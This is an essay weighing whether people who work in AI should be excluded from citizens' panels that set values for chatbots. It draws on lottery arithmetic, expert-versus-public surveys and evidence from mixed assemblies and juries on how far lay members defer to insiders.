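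A supporter of exclusion could reply that insiders are unusual in other ways. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, argue that a procedure that selects voters for their observed competence will often be biased. AI companies similarly hire for skill, and probably for enthusiasm about AI, so a panel with many of their employees would overrepresent both. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* argues that some forms of epistocracy escape such objections and that, for the rest, the objections depend on questionable empirical assumptions. The objection to AI insiders assumes that their values differ from the public's, which surveys of both groups can test.

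### An equal seat and an unequal voice

A pure lottery gives insiders no more than their share of the seats. Suppose that one adult in a hundred is a domain insider and that a panel has 40 members. On average it will contain 0.4 insiders. The chance that it contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$$

and the chance of two or more is only about 6%. The numbers change if insiders are keener to take part. If they were ten times as likely as other people to accept an invitation, they would hold between three and four of the 40 seats on average. Organisers could correct for that with a quota for occupation, of the kind they already use for age and gender, without banning anybody.

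Premise 4 is more plausible as a claim about conversation. One engineer in a room with 39 lay members may change more minds than anyone else there, but so may a retired headteacher who argues well. If every member had to have exactly equal influence, nobody could persuade anybody, and there would be no point in deliberating. The problem is *deference*, which means adopting another member's view because of who they are rather than the reasons they give. Members give up some of their share if they vote with the engineer because she works in AI, but not if she explains why a rule would fail and they see it for themselves.

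How often lay members defer to experts is an empirical question, and experts can influence a panel without being members of it. Ter-Minassian notes that members of the French climate convention, an assembly of 150 citizens that began in 2019, sometimes felt that experts were steering them, although those experts were only there to support the convention.

### From unequal influence to a ban

Even if insiders have too much influence, it does not follow that they should have none. The obvious remedy is to reduce their influence to an equal share. Engineers also use chatbots, have children who use them and live under the panel's rules. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* defends a "necessary interlocutor" principle, which holds that people ought to be included in deliberations over their interests. The article is about people whom others consider too incompetent to vote, but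 the principle applies just as well to those whom others consider too knowledgeable. Barring citizens because of their job is itself the unequal treatment that the argument from legitimacy is meant to prevent.

Supporters of exclusion can answer that courts routinely disqualify people without insulting them or lowering their standing as citizens. A judge who owns shares in a company normally steps aside when that company is on trial, and a court excuses a juror who turns out to be the defendant's cousin.

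The comparison with a judge's recusal is a good answer to the charge that exclusion insults insiders, but it supports a much narrower rule than a ban on everyone who works with AI. A judge steps aside because of her link to one case, not because she knows company law, and she can still hear other cases. A ban on the whole occupation would keep a university researcher off panels about every model, even when the outcome could not affect her. A closer parallel would be to bar OpenAI's employees from a panel on OpenAI's Model Spec. The same reasoning probably extends to a rival's employees, who might benefit if the panel weakened OpenAI's models.

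People who are excluded lose little in practice. If 40 members are drawn from a county of 800,000 people, each resident has a one in 20,000 chance of a seat, and few engineers would miss it. But they could resent the suggestion that their work makes them unfit to judge. Organisers can soften that suggestion by excluding anyone with a large personal stake in the decision, whatever their job.

None of the five steps concerns money or employers. If we add the premise that people should not vote on rules for the company that pays them, a ban on that company's staff follows quite easily. Without that premise, the argument supports only a limit on insiders' influence. Organisers could cap insiders' seats at their share of the population, appoint an outsider as chair, hold secret ballots, or excuse insiders from particular votes, as EU officials can with members of their scientific panel.

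### What makes the public accept a panel

In March 2019, 49 residents of Northern Ireland spent a day in Belfast discussing whether it should stay in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland. Researchers then described the event to 1,018 people who had not attended and asked how far the participants were "people like me", with similar experiences and a similar background. The average answer was 6.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.5 for Northern Ireland's politicians.

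For each extra point of similarity that respondents felt to the members, their willingness to accept the result was 0.57 points higher, also on a scale from 0 to 10, after the researchers adjusted for whether they liked the outcome. Their support for citizens' assemblies in general was about 0.65 points higher per point of similarity. These differences are large for a survey of this kind, but they are correlations. The researchers did not vary who sat on the panel, and people who already like citizens' assemblies may be quicker to see the members as similar to themselves.

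Respondents also rated how important it was for the assembly to include various groups. Every group of ordinary citizens scored above 7 out of 10 on average, even among people on the other side of the constitutional question. Unionists, for example, gave 7.8 to the inclusion of nationalists. Politicians scored 4.3. So respondents accepted members who disagreed with them more readily than they accepted politicians. This might be a reason to exclude AI professionals from an AI panel too, although Northern Ireland had been without a devolved government for over two years, which probably lowered the politicians' score.

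German respondents were friendlier to politicians. In December 2020, Goldberg and Bächtiger showed 2,039 people pairs of imaginary citizens' forums and asked them to pick one from each of six pairs. A computer set the features of every forum at random, so the researchers could isolate the effect of each one. Goldberg (2022) gives the exact figures from the same experiment:

| Change to the forum | Effect on the chance that respondents chose it |
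|---|---|
| Large instead of small | +8.9 percentage points |
| Outcome matches the respondent's own preference | +6.5 |
| Clear majority instead of a narrow one | +5 |
| Citizens with politicians and administrators, instead of citizens alone | +4.1 |
| Volunteers instead of a random selection | −3 |

Since respondents had to choose one forum from each pair, an effect of 4.1 points means that they picked mixed forums about 52% of the time and citizen-only forums about 48%. This mild preference is less than half the effect of forum size. An organiser who wants public acceptance may gain more by doubling the number of members than by choosing a mixed forum over a citizen-only one.

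Goldberg and Bächtiger also found that respondents who spent longer than the median time on the task were more likely to endorse citizen-only forums. Respondents who were unhappy with German democracy were also more open to citizen-only forums, though mostly indifferent between these and mixed forums. Both results suggest that the preference for mixed forums depends on who is answering and how carefully they think.

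Researchers ran a similar experiment with 6,057 people in Finland, Ireland and the United States in 2021 and 2022. Participants again preferred mixed forums, this time by 5.7 points. The preference was weaker among people who had little trust in politics and among those who already knew something about citizens' forums.

These results do not show public support for seating AI engineers. People have a reason to want politicians on a panel, because politicians answer to voters and can turn a recommendation into law. A developer's staff could also help put recommendations into practice, but they do not answer to voters. Trust probably matters too, and the Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted independent experts far more than AI companies. If low trust weakens the appeal of a mixed panel, company engineers would probably reduce public acceptance of the panel more than university researchers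 with the same technical knowledge would, but a ban on the whole occupation would treat the two groups alike.

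## Whether insiders want different things from the public

If AI engineers wanted the same things from a chatbot as the public does, it would hardly matter how many of them sat on a panel. Several research teams have put the same questions to members of the public and to *AI practitioners*, people who develop or study AI systems for a living, and found that practitioners are far more optimistic about AI. It is harder to tell whether they also hold different values, because most of these surveys cover what people expect AI to do, not how they want it to behave.

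### Value rankings from before ChatGPT

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, asked questions close to those a value-setting panel faces. They surveyed a sample of 743 people matched to the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, often labelling data for AI) and 175 AI practitioners. After removing those who failed more than one attention check, they had 516, 607 and 140 left.

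Participants first picked the five most important values from a list of twelve. In the census-matched sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often, which is nearly the opposite of the stereotype that engineers care only whether a system works.

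Participants then rated single values in specific cases, such as a bank's system for predicting who will repay a loan. Practitioners gave most values lower ratings. After the researchers adjusted for gender, race, politics and other traits, practitioners' ratings were 0.10 lower for accountability, 0.09 lower for transparency and 0.08 lower for privacy, on a scale where a typical rating was about 0.8. These differences were about half as large as the 0.18 drop in respondents' accountability ratings when the system recommended films instead of predicting loan repayment. When two values conflicted, the groups mostly agreed. All three put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency, and privacy ahead of performance.

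These results are now mainly of historical interest. Participants answered before ChatGPT existed, and the four systems they considered made predictions or recommendations rather than conversing with users. The practitioners were also an unusual sample, since 156 of the 175 answered an open call on Twitter and the other 19 came from mailing lists at one large technology company. People who volunteer for a survey about responsible AI may well care more about fairness than the average engineer does.

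### Far apart on optimism, close on many worries

The largest American comparison since then is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). In the second half of 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts who had published or spoken at one of 21 AI conferences.

| Opinion | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
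| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| Very or extremely concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Very or extremely concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
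| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The gaps in the top half of the table are very large for opinion research. They extend to medicine, where 84% of experts and 44% of the public expect AI to have a positive impact, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*. But a panel writing a chatbot's constitution votes on matters such as accuracy and bias, which worry the two groups about equally, rather than on whether AI will be good for America. A panel on the automation of jobs would be more likely to split between experts and the public.

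Only 12% of the experts on Pew's list responded, and Pew warns that the results represent only those who did. But a much bigger survey found a similar pattern. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of 4,260 AI researchers in 2024 with surveys of the British public from 2023. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, against 36% of the public. Yet both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

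The gap in optimism has probably widened since. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young ones, had become less positive about AI this year after two years of improving attitudes. Practitioners may have too, but none of these comparisons is recent enough to show it.

### Different beliefs or different values

Two people can care equally about not drowning and still disagree about whether to cross a bridge, because only one of them thinks it is safe. If insiders and the public likewise differ only in what they believe to be true, a good briefing might bring them together, but it will not if they care about different things.

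In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each person saw 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years and separately rated how likely, risky and useful each development was, and whether it would be good or bad overall. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts' average overall rating was −4 and the public's was −20.

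Beliefs about risk and benefit account for essentially all of that difference. The experts saw less risk (19 against 35) and more benefit (15 against −5). When the researchers held both ratings fixed, a gap of about four points remained, but judging from the published averages, the public was then slightly more favourable than the experts. The two groups also largely agreed on which developments were better. Their average ratings of the 71 statements had a correlation of 0.855, where 1 would be a perfect match.

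The two groups may still differ in values, because how useful something seems depends partly on what one wants. Experts also gave risk less weight. A ten-point rise in perceived risk went with a fall of about two points in an expert's overall rating, but nearly four points in a layperson's. On the statement that AI "destroys many jobs", both groups saw about the same risk, yet the experts rated the outcome at +3 and the public at −34. Only about 25 experts saw each statement, so the experts' rating is rough, but it suggests that experts mind the loss of other people's jobs less than those people do.

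Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found a pattern closer to the opposite, in which AI researchers and the public made similar predictions but wanted different rules. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about AI systems that can perceive and feel. The median respondent in each group thought such a system was 50% likely to exist by 2050. But 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build one, compared with 17% of the AI researchers, and 66% of the public supported immediate government regulation, compared with 41% of the AI researchers.

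Differing beliefs may also explain part of this, since more of the public than of the AI researchers (59% against 46%) thought that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI. But a ban on building them would also restrict the researchers' own work. Their answers are what one would expect both from people protecting their work and from people who sincerely think it worthwhile, and a survey cannot distinguish between the two.

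Despite these disagreements, the public still valued researchers' expertise. Dreksler and colleagues asked whose expertise would matter in determining whether an AI system has subjective experience. Most people in both groups gave high ratings to technical AI researchers, to neuroscientists and psychologists, and to AI ethics researchers. Because that question is largely factual, the ratings support hearing from insiders more clearly than giving them a vote.

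### Demographics, knowledge and interest

AI practitioners are disproportionately male and highly educated, so some of what looks like a professional outlook could be the outlook of educated men. Jakesch and colleagues estimated that the shortage of women and Black respondents among the practitioners explained about 15% of their lower importance ratings. The practitioners were also more liberal, with 52% leaning that way, twice the share in the census-matched sample, and this explained about 27% of their different view of fairness.

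By a similar rough calculation, adjusting Pew's figures for gender and race would close at most a third of the 39-point gap between experts and the public. Of the experts who responded, 74% were men, and 63% of the male experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 36% of the female experts. With equal numbers of men and women, the experts' overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%. Half of the experts were Asian, and English-speaking Asian adults are the most optimistic racial group in the public survey. Giving the public the same racial mix as the experts would raise its figure from 17% to about 24%. Adjusting for education might close more of the gap, since 86% of the experts had postgraduate degrees, but Pew published the public's answers only by gender, age and race.

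Technical knowledge seems to matter less than one might expect. In the 2022 survey, familiarity with machine learning did not predict different value priorities. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public. Of the public sample, 30% worked in technology but not in AI, and they did not differ significantly from the rest. But they may know little about how AI works, so this is only weak evidence that knowledge makes no difference.

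Comparing experts with different employers gives the best clue about whether self-interest shapes their views. Experts at private companies were only a little more likely than those at universities to expect AI to have a positive impact on the country (63% against 55%), and both were far above the public's 17%. A company salary therefore cannot be the main source of experts' optimism, although university experts also have a personal stake, since 75% of them expected AI to benefit them personally. On trust in AI companies, university experts were closer to the public than to company experts. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of university experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of company experts.

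People who already trust AI companies are more likely to take jobs at them, so being paid by the companies may not be why employees trust them. But the cause hardly matters to someone organising a panel on how closely to supervise a developer, because excluding company employees would remove the insiders with unusual views on that subject either way. Excluding everyone who works in AI would also remove academics who are as distrustful of the companies as the public is.

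Studies disagree about whether insiders are more permissive than the public on copyright. Practitioners' self-interest should be even clearer here, because they can work faster if they don't need permission to use other people's writing and pictures. Loakman and Lin found that 31% of practitioners, but only 4% of the public, thought companies should be able to train on such material without consent, and they say there may be a conflict of interest. O'Donovan and colleagues found no such gap. In their survey, 47% of university researchers and 43% of industry researchers wanted companies to train only on material whose creators had given explicit permission, compared with 37% of the British public. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", and excluding them raises the public figure to about 49%, almost the same as for university researchers.

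The larger survey deserves more weight here because Loakman and Lin recruited many of their public respondents through Reddit and a website where people exchange surveys. Strong opinions about AI and copyright are easy to find on both.

### How far insiders agree with each other

The expert women in Pew's survey were closer to the general public (19 points apart) than to the expert men (27 points apart) on whether AI will be good for the country. In Loakman and Lin's study, 51% of the AI practitioners expected AI's future effect on society to be negative. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues (2025), in which about 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, 21% were positive and 10% were sceptical.

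O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. The most common answer, malicious use, came from only 11%, and just 3% named existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. One AI engineer on a panel would therefore represent AI engineers poorly, and two could easily disagree. Insiders are most likely to vote the same way on limits to their own work, such as the proposal never to build AI systems that can feel.

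### How many insiders a lottery would select

How much these differences matter depends on how many insiders get seats. Pew found no definitive count of AI experts in the United States. Its own list had 8,377 names, roughly one adult in 30,000, but it left out almost everyone who builds or sells AI without speaking at conferences. The calculation here simply assumes that 0.5% of adults, about 1.3 million Americans, are insiders. That is half the share in the earlier example of a 40-member panel.

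By the same arithmetic, a panel of 100 has a 39% chance of including at least one insider. If insiders are five times as likely as other people to accept, their share of the acceptances rises to about 2.5%, and the panel's chance of including at least one rises to 92%.

| Panel size | Expected insiders, equal acceptance | Chance of at least one | Expected insiders, five times the acceptance | Chance of at least one |
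|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2 | 18% | 1 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 39% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99% | 25 | Almost 100% |

So an organiser who wants no insiders at all cannot rely on the lottery and has to screen for them. But two or three insiders in a hundred barely change a vote. The share of optimists was 39 points higher among Pew's experts than among the public. If insiders match those experts and the other members match the public exactly, giving insiders 2.5% of the seats would raise the panel's share of optimists from 17% to about 18%. Random selection typically moves that share by nearly four points in either direction, so insiders would need about ten of the hundred seats to shift it as much as chance does.

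Keen volunteers tilt every panel the same way, whereas chance imbalances even out over many panels, so there is good reason to set a quota by occupation. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) found that language models already lean towards practitioners' values, which may make organisers especially keen to have a quota.

Having different views is not a reason to exclude insiders altogether. Many groups differ from the average, and organisers use lotteries to bring them together. In Pew's survey, English-speaking Asian adults were twice as likely as white adults to expect AI to be good for the country (31% against 15%), and nobody would propose barring them from a panel. Supporters of a ban need another objection, such as that insiders have a financial stake or have more influence on the discussion than their number of votes suggests.

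But if a company recruits a panel from its own staff and their contacts, insiders could hold most of the seats, and the panel's views could differ from the public's by nearly the full 39 points.

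## Whether lay members defer to insiders

Two or three AI engineers cannot outvote the rest of a hundred-member panel, but they could still decide the result if enough of the others defer to them. Most of the evidence on whether that happens comes from outside AI, from assemblies that seated politicians beside ordinary citizens and from juries that happened to include a nurse, a mechanic or an accountant.

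### Deference, persuasion and domination of talk

Suppose a panel is discussing whether a chatbot should recommend doses of medicine. An engineer on the panel argues that it shouldn't, and by the evening five lay members have come to agree with her. She may have persuaded them by explaining that the model sometimes gives a wrong dose in confident language, which they thought settled the matter. Persuasion of this kind is the reason for having a discussion. They may instead have deferred to her, because they couldn't follow the explanation but assumed that someone who builds these systems must be right. Or she may have dominated the talk, speaking for most of the afternoon while nobody made the opposite case. This can happen even if the other members don't think highly of her.

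Lay members who can't check how often a medical model gets doses wrong may reasonably take an engineer's word for it. But how much risk to accept in return for quick advice is a question of value, and the engineer's job gives her no special authority on that. The two questions tend to come up together, so members who defer on the facts may also defer on the values without noticing.

Researchers can measure who dominates a discussion by counting how often each person speaks. Strandberg, Berg and colleagues (2021) note in *When citizens met politicians* that some scholars instead use "domination" to mean how far opinions move towards those of the more socially advantaged members. This second measure is closer to the worry about insiders, but it doesn't isolate deference either, because good arguments also change opinions.

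To isolate deference, a researcher has to keep the argument the same and change the speaker. Strandberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Beauvais in which the same counterargument changed people's minds more readily when it came from a man than from a woman. Someone studying AI panels could play the same recorded argument to two groups, telling the first that the speaker builds language models and the second that she teaches geography. If the argument changed more minds in the first group, the difference would be due to deference. This would have to be done in a trial run, since lying to a real panel would be hard to defend.

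An easier check is to ask members privately why they changed their minds. Members who were persuaded by an argument can usually state it, while those who deferred may be able to name only the person they followed. This test is rough because members can also repeat an argument they never weighed.

### How much influence a few seats can carry

A simple model shows why deference matters even when insiders are a minority. Suppose that $k$ of a panel's $n$ members are insiders, and that each of them carries $w$ times the weight of a lay member. The insiders' share of the influence is then

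$$\frac{kw}{kw + (n-k)}$$

If each insider's view carries three times the weight of a lay member's ($w = 3$), two insiders on a panel of 12 have 37.5% (6/16) of the total weight with only 17% of the seats.

| Insiders among 12 members | $w = 1$ | $w = 2$ | $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 15% | 21% |
| 2 | 17% | 29% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| 5 | 42% | 59% | 68% |

A *lay majority rule*, which admits insiders but reserves more than half the seats for others, would allow every panel in the table. Yet five insiders with triple weight hold 68% of the influence on a panel with seven lay members. More generally, insiders with $w$ times the weight of a lay member reach half the influence once they hold $1/(1+w)$ of the seats, which is a quarter when $w$ is 3.

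If a panel's decision is treated as a weighted average of what its members wanted at the start, a member's share of influence is their share of the total weight. On a scale where 0 means banning a use of AI and 100 means allowing it freely, ten lay members might start at 40 and two insiders at 80. Equal weights would put the panel at about 47, on the cautious side of the midpoint. Giving each insider triple weight would move it to 55.

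The formula assumes that all the insiders want the same outcome, but AI researchers disagree about a good deal. An engineer who wants tight limits and another who wants none would largely cancel each other out. The formula also does not measure whether influence is good or bad, since an insider who gives excellent reasons could have the same $w$ as one whom everybody follows blindly. And if the panel decides by secret ballot, each member has exactly one vote, so insiders can gain extra weight only by changing other members' minds beforehand.

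### The Irish Constitutional Convention

The values of $w$ in the table are only illustrations. Ireland's Constitutional Convention provides some real data, although for politicians rather than domain insiders. It met from 2012 to 2014 and had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians chosen by their parties, and an independent chair. The government gave it eight topics, including same-sex marriage, the voting age and the electoral system, and the members later added two more.

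The organisers tried to keep the politicians from dominating the discussion. They mixed politicians and citizens at tables of about eight and changed the seating from one meeting to the next. A trained facilitator at each table was responsible for giving everyone an equal chance to speak. Members voted by secret ballot, so no party could check whether its politicians had followed instructions.

*The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2019) reports 560 contributions from citizens and 356 from politicians over eight weekends. Note-takers made a tick each time somebody at their table spoke, whether to agree briefly or to explain a view at length. The article presents the split of 61% to 39% as a per-capita figure, but those are the raw shares of the 916 contributions. Dividing by the number of seats gives about 8.5 contributions per citizen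 and 10.8 per politician, so politicians spoke roughly 1.27 times as often as citizens.

The true ratio may be higher, because politicians sent substitutes more often than citizens did and some may have been absent. Politicians held a third of the seats but filled in only 93 of the 403 questionnaires returned at the end of the weekends, or 23%. If they also made up 23% of the people in the room, each politician present spoke about 2.1 times as often as each citizen. Busy politicians may have attended but skipped the questionnaire, so 2.1 is better treated as a high estimate.

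Citizens and politicians answered a questionnaire item on whether some participants had tended to dominate the discussion. Only 14% of the citizens' answers and 9% of the politicians' agreed, while 71% of the citizens' answers disagreed. The answers didn't identify who had dominated, so some of the complaints may have been about other citizens. In interviews with nine citizen members, most said that the politicians had not tried to take over. One recalled, "They'd say what they had to say, and then they'd shut up." A few had noticed subtler tactics, such as guiding the note-taker's summary of the discussion.

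Complaints were more common when the subject was technical. On the two weekends about the electoral system, 15% and 16% of members thought that some people had dominated, rising to 20% for parliamentary reform. On the other weekends with published figures, the share was between 6% and 12%. But politicians also had the most to gain or lose on the electoral system and parliamentary reform, so the extra complaints could come from their knowledge, their stake in the outcome or both. Insiders on an AI panel discussing limits on AI companies would also have both knowledge and a stake.

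Farrell and colleagues found some evidence that politicians affected the outcome on electoral reform, a change that could have cost them their seats. Before the debate, four of the seven politicians who answered opposed changing the system, compared with seven of the 24 citizens. Afterwards, five of the 20 members who had favoured change opposed it, and two of the 11 opponents supported it.

Support for reform among these 31 members fell from 20 to 17, which is still a majority, so the article overstates the change when it describes a shift from favouring reform to opposing it. The published breakdown also doesn't separate citizens from politicians, so some of those who changed their minds may have been politicians. Without a citizen-only group discussing the same question, nobody can tell whether citizens would have become less supportive after hearing the arguments even if no politicians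 had been present.

Before the debate on lowering the voting age, 71% of politicians and 50% of citizens were in favour. If citizens generally copied politicians, their support should have risen noticeably, but only three of the 24 opponents came to support the change and two of the 31 supporters stopped supporting it, for a net gain of one. Opinion moved much more on same-sex marriage, which all six politicians who answered supported. Seven of the 11 initial opponents came to support it. That could be deference, but it could equally be the result of people thinking hard about a moral question, perhaps for the first time.

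Farrell and colleagues recommend that future mixed panels choose their politicians at random and avoid topics in which politicians have a vested interest. An AI panel would find the second recommendation difficult to follow, since such panels are often held to decide what AI companies may do.

### Britain and Finland

In 2015 a British research project called Democracy Matters tried both designs, with one assembly in Sheffield and another in Southampton. Both spent two weekends on how to devolve power to the English regions. A chapter by Harris, Farrell and Suiter in the *De Gruyter Handbook of Citizens' Assemblies* (Reuchamps, Vrydagh and Welp, 2023) gives the Sheffield assembly 32 citizens and no politicians, and the Southampton one 23 citizens and six local politicians. (Eichler (2016) reported 45 members each, including 15 politicians in Southampton, which may have been the plan.)

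Citizens in Southampton were more inclined than those in Ireland to feel that some members had dominated. When researchers asked further, the citizens said they mostly meant the politicians. Flinders, Ghose and colleagues concluded in *Democracy Matters* (2016), as quoted by Farrell and colleagues, that including politicians lowers the quality of deliberation, "at least in the short term". By the handbook's count, politicians held 21% of the seats in Southampton and 33% in Ireland, so their share of seats cannot explain why the Southampton citizens felt more dominated.

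Time is a better explanation. The Irish members met over 14 months, and one politician later described how an "us and them" mood at the first meeting gave way to friendships. Facilitation may matter too. Ireland had trained facilitators, while *Pedagogy and Deliberative Democracy*, by Prosser, Flinders and colleagues, reports that student volunteers led the small groups in the British project. An AI panel that meets for a weekend or two would be closer to the Southampton assembly than to the Irish one in length, and in facilitation too unless it pays for good facilitators.

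One weakness of the British comparison is that the two assemblies were in different cities with different people. A Finnish experiment avoided this by randomly assigning 171 citizens to small groups in an online panel on city-centre transport, which the city of Turku held in May 2020. Ten groups had only citizens, while 11 also had local councillors, nearly always two. *The Development of Democratic Attitudes and Civic Virtues in a Deliberative Mini-Public* (Värttö, Jäske and colleagues) reports that the councillors' presence made no difference to how citizens rated the discussion or how inclusive they found it.

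In the mixed groups, 77% of citizens agreed that having councillors there had helped them understand the topic. Yet Harris and colleagues note in the handbook that these citizens gained no more knowledge than citizens in the other groups. The test may not have covered what the councillors taught. People may also have felt better informed because someone important was in the group, which would be worrying on a panel where that person works for an AI company.

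Participants' feeling that a discussion was fair is weak evidence that it was. In the Finnish municipality of Korsholm, citizens and politicians met in early 2018 to discuss a merger with a neighbouring city. Strandberg and colleagues coded 3,404 contributions from these meetings and found that politicians spoke more than their share, even though trained facilitators tried to keep the discussion equal. Yet citizens and politicians gave much the same answers when asked how equal it had been. So a questionnaire can miss that one group dominated the discussion, and it would be even worse at detecting deference, which people may not notice in themselves.

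The Korsholm politicians spoke more partly because citizens kept asking them questions. They also gave more reasons and cited outside evidence more often, which is some evidence that any influence they had came from persuasion rather than deference. Members of an AI panel would probably also turn to an engineer whenever they wanted to know how a model works. If a facilitator cut her off to equalise speaking time, it would annoy the members who had asked.

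Reasons seem to matter in the Swiss canton of Glarus as well, where a citizen assembly decides on government proposals. Gerber and Mueller (2017), in *When the people speak*, analysed 500 speeches from 2000 to 2012. Challenges to the government's proposals were more likely to succeed if speakers argued well for them. Politicians were also better at deliberating than ordinary citizens, so those who win there may do so because of their arguments rather than their status. However, skill and status usually go together outside an experiment, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

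### Assemblies that left politicians out

If politicians might dominate the other members, the simple answer is to leave them out. The Netherlands and the Canadian provinces of British Columbia and Ontario left them out in the 2000s, when each asked a citizens' assembly to consider its electoral system. The organisers screened politicians out of the lottery and did not invite them to address the members.

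None of the three assemblies changed policy. In British Columbia and Ontario the proposals went to referendums, and the major parties stayed silent during both campaigns. Farrell and colleagues argue that leaving politicians out of the assemblies gave the parties a good excuse not to get involved, and that the parties could defeat awkward proposals by ignoring them. Critics in British Columbia also questioned the assembly's judgement because it had heard no political voices. The Irish government's mixed design reduced the risk of this happening in Ireland.

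The results in Ireland were better. According to Harris and colleagues, its Convention made 38 recommendations and the government rejected only eight outright, though many of the accepted ones were still waiting for a referendum when they wrote. In 2015 voters approved same-sex marriage, the first time a recommendation from a panel of this kind had led to a constitutional change.

But the topics probably explain a lot of the difference. Parties that won power under an electoral system have little reason to campaign for a new one, whoever sat on the assembly. Ireland's next assembly, from 2016 to 2018, had no politicians and recommended removing the constitutional ban on abortion. The government held a referendum, and voters approved the change. So a panel can exclude the people who will have to act on its advice and still have that advice adopted, if those people are open to it.

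Politicians are useful on a panel largely because they can defend its recommendations in parliament afterwards. An AI engineer could do something similar only if the recommendations went to her own employer, but then she would also have the most obvious conflict of interest. A university researcher would have less of a conflict, but no power to make a company do anything.

### Experts on juries

Jurors with relevant jobs are a closer match for AI engineers in one respect, because they know things the other jurors don't and nobody selected them for that knowledge. The American Bar Foundation's *How Civil Juries Really Decide Cases* (2007) describes a study in which researchers filmed the deliberations of 50 civil juries in Arizona, mostly in cases about car accidents and other injuries. In questionnaires after the trials, 13% of jurors named something in their work that they thought relevant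 to the case. The researchers found relevant occupations, such as nurse and attorney, among another 10%. That makes nearly two "embedded experts" on a typical jury of eight.

Jurors who claimed occupational expertise tended to take a more active part than others and believed they had more influence. About a third of all jurors directed at least 90% of their partisan remarks towards helping one party, but those who claimed expertise were much less likely to do so. Shari Diamond, who led the project, thought they probably saw the cases in more complicated terms.

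In some examples from the jury room, jurors with expertise seem to have persuaded the others. In a complex financial case, an accountant explained the expert testimony to the rest of the jury. In another case, an engineer pointed out that the two sides' experts were assuming different methods of producing a fire. Other jurors could check both explanations against what they had heard in court. A mechanic's contribution is harder to classify. He told his fellow jurors that the metal around a car's tailpipe was so thin that a bicycle could have bent it as badly. He gave a reason, but the others had little way of knowing whether he was right about the metal, and no lawyer could cross-examine him.

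The project's figures on forepersons, the jurors who chair the deliberations, show how far talk and influence can diverge. Forepersons talked twice as much as other jurors on average. If talk were influence, $w$ would be 2, and one foreperson would hold 22% of the influence on a jury of eight. But when the researchers asked jurors how they would have decided the case alone, 62% of forepersons agreed with the jury's verdict, compared with 59% of the others. Talking twice as much had got them almost nothing, at least by this measure. (Forepersons may have changed their own minds during the discussion, so the comparison is not perfect.)

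Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2014), in *Embedded Experts on Real Juries*, combined the recordings with two surveys. In one, 167 experienced trial attorneys reported on expert jurors in their recent cases. In the other, 128 judges and attorneys evaluated examples of what such jurors had done. Diamond and colleagues concluded that excusing these jurors altogether, as some scholars had proposed, would be too drastic and would make juries less varied.

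Jurors were unsure what to do with their knowledge. One complained that the court had told them both to use their experience and to ignore anything not in evidence. New York's courts instruct professionals to keep their expertise out of the jury room, and were the only courts to do so when Post wrote *Experts on Juries* (2006). An AI panel could give its members clearer guidance, for example that an engineer may explain how a model works but should say when she is instead describing what she wants it to do.

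### How far the evidence carries over to AI engineers

Studies of politicians probably overstate how much an engineer would dominate a panel's discussion. Few engineers argue for a living, as politicians do. Politicians may also have power over what happens to a panel's recommendations, and Harris and colleagues suggest that knowing this can make citizens give politicians' opinions extra weight. An engineer from outside the company that commissioned the panel has no such power.

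The Irish evidence may well understate how much lay members would defer to insiders on an AI panel. Most adults have opinions about politicians and are used to doubting them, and the Irish citizens already knew enough about 17-year-olds to discuss the voting age. Few people could say whether an engineer is right that a proposed rule would make a chatbot useless. AI is closer to the subjects of the technical weekends in Ireland than to those of the moral ones, and members who can't assess an engineer's reasons have to decide whether to trust the engineer.

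How lay members judge an insider will depend on where she works. Given the public's low trust in AI companies, members might discount what a company engineer tells them but readily accept the same claim from a professor. The professor would then have the larger $w$, even if her research depended on the company's money, unless the organisers made her disclose that funding.

The jury findings are encouraging about the effect of expert members' knowledge, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of their interests. An accountant on the jury in a financial case has the knowledge of one of Guerrero's interested experts, but usually doesn't care who wins. Expert jurors could easily stop being even-handed if the verdict changed the rules for their own profession. Juries also hear witnesses from both sides, so there is often someone to contradict the expert juror. A value-setting panel would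 have to arrange this by choosing briefers who disagree.

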